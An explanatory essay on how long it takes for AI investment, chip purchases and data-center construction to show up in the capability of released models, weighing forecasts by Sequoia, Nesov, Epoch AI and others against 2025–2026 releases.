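# Time lags between AI investment, data-center construction and the capability of released models

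## The steps between a spending decision and a released model

Companies that develop artificial intelligence train and run their models in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, describes them in its overview *AI data centers* as warehouses full of specialized chips that can draw as much power as a small city. Somebody has to pay for the chips and buildings well before anyone can use the resulting model. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex, and the large technology companies report it every quarter. Models come out on a separate schedule, when a developer finishes one and decides to release it.

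Much of this year's spending buys computers that no released model has used yet, while this year's models were developed on computers bought earlier. A chart that compares spending and capability in the same year can therefore make capability seem to grow faster or slower than spending when the difference comes only from the time lag.

Alderson argues in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 were probably products of the chips in place in 2024, not of the far larger installations that followed. Whether he is right, and how far capability lags spending, depends on the steps between the decision to spend and the release.

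### From a commitment to a working cluster

A project starts with a commitment, an announced or contracted intention to spend. Commitments often cover several years, and companies sometimes cancel them. The next steps depend on how much computing power the developer wants, and Epoch AI distinguishes several cases. A developer with modest needs rents chips from a cloud company and can start almost at once. One that needs tens of thousands of chips will usually buy them, which means negotiating and then waiting for delivery. At hundreds of thousands of chips, the developer often needs a new data center. At the largest scales there are too few chip factories, so the project may also have to wait for one to be built.

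To build a new data center, a builder first needs land, a source of power, and local permits for the buildings, water and air quality. Air quality matters because the backup diesel generators pollute. Most large sites end up on the grid, but a builder in a hurry can put a power plant on the site and connect to the grid later. The builder can also start the permitting process before the funding is in place.

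Data-center construction follows a sequence visible from above. Crews clear the land, put roofs on the buildings, and install cooling units, generators and a substation around them. Epoch AI uses these signs to date progress at each site. Large campuses come online in stages, so one building can be running while the plot next to it is still empty. Working on several buildings in parallel shortens the wait only up to a point, since a builder may want to see the first one running before starting the others. Plans can also change, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

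Chip orders can overlap with nearly all of this. A buyer can order during construction and aim to take delivery as the halls become ready. Installation cannot overlap in the same way, because servers need a hall with working power and cooling before technicians can connect them into a cluster, a large group of chips that can share a single task. A late building therefore delays every later step, and it can delay spending too. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, could not deliver contracted capacity on time because an outside data center developer had fallen behind schedule. Its capital spending for the quarter was $1.9 billion, less than expected, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026*. The company's chief executive called demand "relentless", though the spending figure alone might have suggested that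 demand was weak.

A project has operational capacity only when its chips are in place, powered and usable. The lead time is the time from the decision to build or buy until that point. Epoch AI uses the term differently, for the whole period from planning a model to deploying it, and concedes that a precise definition is tricky. It measures a chip factory's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips and full production.

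The usual unit for comparing clusters is the H100-equivalent, because chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. It expresses a chip's peak computing speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, and chips can be slower in practice.

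Figures also differ in whether they describe a stock, meaning all the computing power in existence at a date, or a flow, meaning the amount added over a period. When Epoch AI launched its database of chip sales, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which is a stock, and spending on chips of tens of billions of dollars per quarter, which is a flow. Capex pays for the flow, but a developer trains on whatever share of the stock it can get, including chips bought years before.

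### From a working cluster to a released model

Researchers can do some of the work on a model while the cluster is still under construction. They collect and clean the training data. They also run experiments on the computers they already have, partly to learn how well a method works with increasing computing power before they use it in a very large run.

Pre-training is the first phase of training and usually the longest. The model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that this phase uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training compute, the usual measure of a run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running for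 longer.

A large pre-training run needs a working cluster, so training the biggest models can depend on finishing construction first. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first tried to arrange the training of its model Grok 3 through Oracle's cloud, then decided to acquire the chips itself, and had to build its Colossus cluster before training could start. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* argues more generally that once a new generation of models needs several hundred thousand chips, construction time adds to training time. This dependence has weakened because developers have become better at spreading one run over several data centers.

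Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a usable product. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. They can also post-train an existing model further and release an improved version without repeating pre-training. Some releases therefore depend little on the newest cluster, and they can't be identified by release date alone.

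Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They test for dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. They also add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful content. Then they deploy it to their own staff, private customers or the public. The release lag is the time from when capacity becomes operational to the public release of a model trained on it. The total lag is the lead time plus the release lag.

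Comparing released models with the spending behind them requires a measure of capability that works across years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) is poorly suited to this because the best models eventually score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with 41. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others using models that have been tested on more than one, and models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. A score means little on its own, but it lets readers compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

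### Dates for the money and dates for the model

One could date the investment from at least five events: the announcement, the contract, the recording of capital expenditure in the accounts, the sale of the chips, or the start of operation.

Announcements come first and are the least reliable, since the company can still change its mind. Contracts are more binding, but companies can sign them long before the computers are running. CoreWeave's contracts generally start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company reported 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power and about 0.59 gigawatts of active power. By the middle of 2026 the figures were roughly 3.7 and 1.5 gigawatts, The Energy Mag reports. Microsoft has a similar gap on a larger scale. At the end of June 2026, it had signed $329.1 billion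 of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun, according to its annual filing, as cited by the newsletter techstock01 in *Microsoft*. Those leases will start between its 2027 and 2033 fiscal years.

Recorded capex comes from company accounts, so it depends on accounting rules as well as on spending. In July 2026 Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the calendar year from about $190 billion to about $175 billion but left its spending plans largely intact, according to CFO Dive. The company had extended the assumed life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25. As a result, more of its future leases will be classed as operating leases, which do not count as capex, instead of finance leases, which do. Finance chief Amy Hood's explanation of the change appears in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

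Capex also combines purchases that become useful at different times. Of the $41 billion that Microsoft recorded for the June quarter, two thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest on long-lived ones such as data centers and leases, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A processor going into a finished data center will be in use long before a data center that is still a foundation. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, so the capex behind a model usually appears in another company's accounts.

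Chip sales are closer to the hardware, but they still precede its use. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) warn in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that chips may not be running yet when the seller, such as AMD, recognizes the revenue. They also use this delay between sale and use when counting the Amazon chips at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, in January 2026. They could not confirm that a million chips were running there, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired that many.

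The date a data center becomes operational matters most for training, but it is rarely a single day. It can be defined as the day the first building starts up or the day the site passes some capacity threshold. Epoch AI uses a threshold of one gigawatt of total facility power, which a campus can pass with more buildings still to come. Epoch AI's cost estimates also assign the capital needed for a site to the time it becomes operational, regardless of when the owner paid. A chart of those estimates and a chart of reported capex could therefore both be labeled "data center spending" but put the same dollar in different years.

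A model has four obvious dates: when training ends, when staff start using it, when selected customers get access, and when the public does. Public release is the easiest date to find, but it is also the latest. A developer can delay it further by holding back a finished model for more testing, without any change in what the model can do. The end of training and the start of internal use are closer to when the capability first existed, but outsiders often cannot see them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internally deployed systems among the things that the public and policymakers know least about.

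### One project, measured several ways

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, builds a cluster and trains one model on it. The dates below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and don't indicate how long real projects take.

| Event | Date | Months until public release |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves and announces the project | January 2024 | 35 |
| Larkfield signs the construction contract | June 2024 | 30 |
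| First capex appears in the accounts | September 2024 | 27 |
| Chip maker records the first sale | August 2025 | 16 |
| First building operational | November 2025 | 13 |
| Whole cluster operational | February 2026 | 10 |
| Pre-training ends | June 2026 | 6 |
| Post-training ends, staff start using the model | August 2026 | 4 |
| Selected customers get access | October 2026 | 2 |
| Public release | December 2026 | 0 |

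The delay is 35 months from the announcement to the public release, 12 months from the first chip sale to internal use, and four months from the completed cluster to the end of pre-training. All three figures are correct, so people can disagree about whether the delay is long or short even if they agree about what happened and when.

Larkfield's lead time is 25 months and its release lag is 10 months if the dividing point is the completed cluster, or 22 and 13 months if it is the first building. The total lag is 35 months either way, but using the first building attributes three months of it to the researchers instead of the builders.

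The spending is also spread over several years, which adds a further complication. If the cluster has one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, Epoch AI's cost model puts the site at about $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Larkfield might record $4 billion of this in 2024 during early construction, $29 billion in 2025 as construction peaks and most of the servers arrive, and the last $5 billion in early 2026. An annual chart would then pair the $29 billion with the models released in 2025, none of which used the finished cluster, and the $5 billion with the model that did. If Larkfield had rented the cluster under an operating lease, its own chart would show the new model but no capex for the cluster.

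## The view that today's models show the spending of a year or more ago

Some investors and forecasters think that delays like Larkfield's are normal, and that the models on sale reflect the spending of a year or more earlier. If they are right, a disappointing year for new models is weak evidence against the current spending. They disagree about the length of the delay, partly because some count from the building and others from the chips.

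### Counting from the building or from the chips

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argued in the summer of 2024 that AI spending would take a long time to show up in models. Until then, a developer that wanted to go from 15,000 chips to 25,000 could usually find room in an existing data center. Developers wanted about 300,000 chips for the next generation of models, which meant adding 18 to 24 months of construction to the 6 to 12 months that training had taken. The large technology companies had raised their annualized capital expenditure from $138 billion to $229 billion over the previous year, and Sequoia treated the extra $91 billion as a rough measure of new AI data-center construction. It expected this spending to produce results between late 2025 and early 2026, when it would become clear whether the larger models could bring in new revenue.

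These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If construction started in July 2024 and took 18 to 24 months, it would finish between January and July 2026. After training, the first models would be ready between July 2026 and July 2027. Sequoia's window is plausible for the buildings if some were already under construction, but it leaves little time for training.

Alderson calculated a shorter delay by tracking the chips. He started with Morgan Stanley's estimates of how TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, would allocate its capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging step used for nearly all leading AI chips. The estimated total rose from 117,000 wafers in 2023 to 370,000 in 2024, and was projected to reach 670,000 in 2025 and a million in 2026.

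To convert the wafers into computing power, he then had to guess how many chips fit on a wafer and which chips each company would ship. For 2025, for example, he assumed that 80% of Nvidia's output was Blackwell, the generation after the H100. He calls the conversion "napkin math". He estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows from about 36 exaFLOPs in 2024 to about 100 in 2025 and more than 220 in 2026, which is the sixfold increase in his title.

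Alderson's absolute figures can't be right. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision long used for training, so one cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 100 exaFLOPs, nearly three times his total for the whole world in 2024. He probably got the units wrong by a factor of about a thousand. This doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the ratio between one year and the next.

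Alderson allows at least a month between a chip leaving TSMC and going into use, and more for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a Blackwell product whose liquid cooling reportedly leaked and overheated. He allows at least six more months from a working chip to the end of training. Those minimums add up to seven months, but he puts the usual total at about 12, so he traces the models of late 2025 back to the chips of 2024.

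Alderson's argument depends mostly on the six months, for which he offers no measurement. He also overstated his case when he wrote that none of the computing power added in 2025 and 2026 had finished a training run. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and NVIDIA lists both GB200 systems and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, among the hardware used to train and run it. Few GB200s were in use before 2025.

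Alderson and Sequoia could both be right, because they track different parts of capital spending. If Sequoia's timelines are correct, processors bought in mid-2024 could have helped train a model released in late 2025, but data centers started in mid-2024 could not have.

### Whether scaling had stopped, or was waiting

For several years, developers had improved their models by scaling, or training them with more and more computing power. In the autumn of 2024, news reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were no longer producing much better models. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. These developments made it seem that scaling had stopped working.

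In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI offered a different explanation, that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and another step of that size would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that such a run needs at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. He said it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half of them for three months when OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

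He also considered the old pace unrealistic, because a hundredfold step every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year. A step every three years requires almost five times as much each year, which he thought might be feasible. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about OpenAI's Stargate data-center program and xAI's Colossus 2. He wrote that they take time to build, so people should "let the labs cook".

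Transformer also reports a rival explanation, that developers could get similar gains much more cheaply by training existing models to reason. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of chips has more reason to choose the cheaper method.

Other cases are harder to blame on a shortage. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong and estimates the size of clusters and training runs from public information, calculated from Meta's announcement that the training run for Llama 4 Behemoth took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 32,000 chips, although Meta should have had a cluster of more than 100,000. He had no explanation for this. GPT-4.5 also fits the view poorly, because it disappointed people even though the next cluster had arrived. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained it on about 100,000 H100s with some 15 times the compute of GPT-4.

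Nesov thinks developers were also waiting for hardware to run the models on. A very large model runs efficiently only if a group of tightly connected chips has enough memory to hold it. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while a GB200 rack has 14. GB200 racks came out in 2024, but in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov did not expect there to be enough of them to serve a large model to all of OpenAI's users until mid to late 2026. He thinks Google and Anthropic could release bigger models in late 2025 because they could use Google's and Amazon's chips, which come in larger groups.

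If he is right, a developer can have enough hardware to train a model well before it has enough to sell it widely. The first part of a new generation of hardware usually comes online several months to a year before the bulk of it, and that part is enough to start training but not to serve every customer. The total lag then depends on when the hardware for training and the hardware for customers are each installed, and the hardware for customers may be finished last.

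### A slowdown would also show up late

If released models lag behind construction as it speeds up, they should also lag as it slows down. Nesov expects construction to slow. His *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips behind GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system would be about 160 times as fast, or 3.55 times per year, and much of that growth came from higher spending. On the same trend, a single training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as its price falls, by about 1.4 times per year.

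Later in 2025 Nesov thought the slowdown could begin sooner. He expected the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 to draw about 2 gigawatts, compared with 5 if the trend had continued. But models trained on 2026 hardware might come out only in 2027 or 2028, so the slowdown might not show in released models until 2028 or 2029. Until then, people would see rapid progress and could easily assume that construction was keeping pace. He has since raised his guess for the cluster behind a 2028 model to 3 gigawatts, so it is uncertain how sharp the slowdown will be.

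A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects an even longer delay, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger clusters and training methods would keep improving for a while even if the supply of chips stopped growing. If computing power slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect obviously slower progress only around 2031 or 2032. Measurements of construction time alone can't test this estimate, since it also depends on how long research takes.

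### Checking the forecasts

People can use the argument "wait for the next cluster" to excuse any result. If a model disappoints, its defenders can blame old chips, and if the next one disappoints too, another cluster will be under construction. David Cahn comes close to making a similarly untestable claim in *AI in 2026*, a set of predictions for Sequoia from December 2025. He estimated that the average AI data center takes about two years to build, and reasoned that 2026 would bring either a lot of new capacity or a lot of delays, one of which was almost certain to happen. But he did predict delays, and said one sign of them would be companies storing new chips in warehouses because they had nowhere to install them.

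A forecast with a date can fail, and holders of this view have made several.

| Forecast | Made in | Result by December 2026 | Evidence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital: mid-2024 spending bears fruit in late 2025 to early 2026 | Mid-2024 | About right for new chips, too early for a very large new cluster | Company statements |
| Nesov: Blackwell-trained models in 2026, with 2 to 4 times more compute | Early 2025 | Right about the chips, probably right about the compute | Company statements for the chips, outsiders' estimates for the compute |
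| Nesov: at most about 10^28 FLOP for a model in late 2026 | Early 2025 | No sign of a larger one | Outsiders' estimates |
| Josh You, in Transformer: no new 10^27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027 | Late 2025 | Wrong if the estimates for 2026 models are right | Outsiders' estimates |

Models trained on new hardware did appear within Sequoia's window. OpenAI followed GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which it trained and served entirely on GB200 systems, according to NVIDIA. A model trained on the kind of cluster Sequoia had described took longer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The size of that run also fits Epoch AI's forecast, in *Why GPT-5 used less training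 compute than GPT-4.5*, that OpenAI would probably go back to larger runs with GPT-6.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. They were Grace Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 by Nesov's figures, which makes about 250,000 H100-equivalents, not far from Sequoia's 300,000. The total would be half that if OpenAI counts each of the two processors in a Blackwell package as a GPU, as Nvidia's chief executive has proposed. September 2026 is about half a year after Sequoia's window but within the July 2026 to July 2027 range implied by Sequoia's durations, so its estimate of the delay was more accurate for this model than its date.

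Nesov's forecast about Blackwell came true, but the early examples are weaker evidence than they seem. NVIDIA's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex leaves open whether OpenAI did the pre-training on Blackwell or only the later stages. Microsoft certainly pre-trained a model on Blackwell, since Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that MAI-Base-1 used 8,192 GB200 GPUs. The model uses 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and learned from about 33.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this was a small run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 took.

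The best evidence on the amount of compute is Nesov's own estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In a spring 2026 comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, he reasons that each leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025 and could have used 300 megawatts for one training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either group performs about 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the 16-bit format developers used before. Three months at 40% of full speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is two to four times his figure for GPT-4.5, depending on which format OpenAI used for that model, so it matches his forecast.

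But Nesov made both the forecast and the estimate that confirms it. He also reached the estimate by assuming that Anthropic used the capacity it probably had, so it can't show that capacity determined the size of the run. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AI 2027*, he says his figure for the size of Mythos 5 holds only if Anthropic trained it on about 200,000 H100s. His methods can also give different results. For Anthropic's earlier Opus 4, one gave 3 trillion parameters and another gave 7 trillion. Elon Musk has put Opus at 5 trillion.

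If Mythos 5 did take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, the wait for larger runs was shorter than Josh You thought, because a run of a size he didn't expect until 2027 had finished by the spring of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but companies that keep their figures private may have done larger ones. Astra's training may also have reached the size You didn't expect until 2027. At 40% of full speed for three months, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no compute figure, and it credits reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

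*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, should be easier to settle. It asks whether a model with at least 10^27 FLOP of training compute will be published before 1 June 2027. The answer will be based on the developer's statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate. The question counts post-training compute as well, so the answer could be yes even if You's claim about pre-training was right.

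All of these forecasts are about hardware and dates, but people who tell critics to wait also expect the new clusters to produce clearly better models. Alderson expected this, while Nesov was more cautious. He wrote in early 2025 that three to five times more training compute would not change much by itself, and that talk of a slowdown would return by 2027 if reinforcement learning for reasoning failed to scale.

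Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, and how much it improved on the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own comparison, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific computing tasks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability index, it rose only from 60.9 to 61.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

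## The view that construction delays explain little

A data center can take years to build without holding back the next model. The developer may get computing power elsewhere, need only a small part of what the industry is building, or train a better model on the chips it already has. If this usually happens, moving a chart of AI spending a year or two to the right will not make it line up with a chart of capability.

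### Computing power without construction

OpenAI has expanded mainly by renting computing capacity, an approach its finance chief, Friar (2026), describes as "partnering rather than owning". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, she reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Gigawatts understate this growth, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the three figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the method assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's recent sales, and calculates how many of each type the added power could run. The 2025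 figure has a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, partly because OpenAI may have included cooling in its gigawatts. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which makes a large error less likely.

Anthropic got capacity even more suddenly. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built in Memphis for its own models. Anthropic expected to have the site's 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Epoch AI counts them as about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By contrast, an agreement that Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom in April won't start to provide capacity until 2027, at least eight months after the signing.

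Anthropic's spending rose just as fast. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on computing power in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion, according to its IPO prospectus, as described in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

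A developer can also take chips from its other products. When OpenAI ended its video generator Sora, chief executive Sam Altman said in April 2026 that the company needed to concentrate its computing power on the next generation of "automated researchers" (quoted in *GPT 6*, a page of news about the model).

But renting mostly shifts the construction delay to the data center's owner. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic could therefore start using Colossus 1 within weeks only because another company had finished a second cluster.

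xAI spent about $6 billion on Colossus 1 in 2024, so roughly two years passed between much of that spending and Anthropic's use of the chips. The deal shortened Anthropic's lead time, but the delay for any Anthropic model trained there would be unusually long if measured from xAI's spending. There may be no such model, because Anthropic said the capacity was for its subscribers, although moving them to Colossus 1 could free chips elsewhere for training.

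Most large rentals are agreed before the computing capacity is available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centers, with 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment, that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use. Investors lent about $15.2 billion for them before construction began, and Fluidstack starts paying rent only when the developers deliver the capacity. A chart of Anthropic's spending would therefore leave out the construction period and show a much shorter delay than a chart of the lenders' spending. Some of the waits are long. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing power, of which $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

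A company that needs chips soon may have to pay far more for them. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. Epoch AI thinks these are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which makes the price around $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and rental prices in general rose by only about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Part of the difference is probably a premium for getting so many chips at short notice.

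OpenAI's growth also depended on construction. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI had kept the same share of that stock, it would have ended the year with about 1.16 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million. It would therefore have had two-thirds of its year-end computing power just by growing as fast as the world's stock, and the other third came from taking a larger share.

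The evidence that developers can move chips into training is even weaker. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its computing power for research and development than for serving users, but in 2025 it split that power about evenly between the two. Although closing Sora may have freed some chips, OpenAI's overall shift in 2025 was towards serving users.

### How little of the spending pays for frontier training

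Researchers could learn little about the leading models from even a perfect record of construction dates if most of the new data centers did other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at 1 million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000.

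The world total is harder to estimate because some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by then were not yet running. If the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million were in use, and the three companies' roughly 3.4 million would be 21% of the total. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were in use, and their share would be 28%.

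In September 2026, Epoch AI published more careful estimates, which also cover the AI labs inside Google and Meta. The table gives the middle estimate for each developer in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
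| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 times |

By the new figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 22 to 30% of the world total, almost the same as before. All five developers together had 38% if 16 million H100-equivalents were in use, or about half if only 12 million were. The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips for tasks such as recommending posts and choosing ads. DeepMind could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but this share includes both outside customers and businesses using Google's Gemini models.

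The share that goes into training a released model is much smaller. About half of OpenAI's computing power served users in 2025, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If the same was true of all three companies in 2025, final training runs used at most 5 to 7% of the world's operational computing power. The training run for GPT-6 Astra used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, which would have been under 2% of the world total at the end of 2025, months before OpenAI released the model.

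Capital expenditure is an even looser measure. The large cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but part of that pays for upkeep and future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Capex has also grown much more slowly than OpenAI's computing power. The large cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.9 over two years, while OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Allowing for a delay can't close this gap. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 every year, spending two years ago was lower by a factor of 2.9 but was growing at the same rate. Part of the gap exists because a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, and part because OpenAI was taking a larger share.

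This is a good reason not to compare total capex with the best models, whatever delay one assumes. It is a weaker reason to think that construction delays don't matter, because a shortage of its own chips could still hold a developer back. Josh You thought a run on 200,000 chips would have used too much of OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the same run would have used little more than a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, if the chips were H100s. That change came from new capacity, regardless of who paid for it.

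The leading developers also cannot keep increasing their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total, and their computing power quadruples every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

More recent data suggest they could reach the limit sooner. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total stock also grows at 2.5 times a year and the two companies keep quadrupling theirs each year, they would reach 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. They would probably struggle to get enough computing power before then, because other companies have already reserved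 much of the remaining capacity under long contracts.

After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the industry installs chips, and construction delays would affect them directly. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress wouldn't stop if spending levelled off, because the stock of computing power would keep growing for years and researchers could still train new models with it.

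### Better models from the same chips

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a model that improved without a larger training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole training run, including post-training, very likely took less computing power than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model, so the compute comparison depends on outside estimates.

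In Epoch AI's explanation, developers until 2024 typically put about 100 times as much computing power into pre-training as into post-training. Then new reinforcement-learning methods taught models to reason through a problem before answering, and the results kept improving as developers put more computing power into these methods. Tripling the computing power for post-training became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training.

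To illustrate this, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. But it is large enough that OpenAI could spend more on post-training and get a better model than GPT-4.5 with less total computing power.

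OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had reason not to wait. It chose a smaller model and had it ready by August 2025.

Other developers' models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would make them more than 50 times as large over the same period. A forecast that assumed the best models would need the largest runs would have greatly overestimated their training compute.

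Some improvements need no new training. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, had risen from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. OpenAI had improved how the surrounding software keeps earlier reasoning and manages the information given to the model. GPT-6 Astra, the product of a much larger training run, later scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3, so better software had achieved only part of the possible improvement, though OpenAI may have used a different set of tasks.

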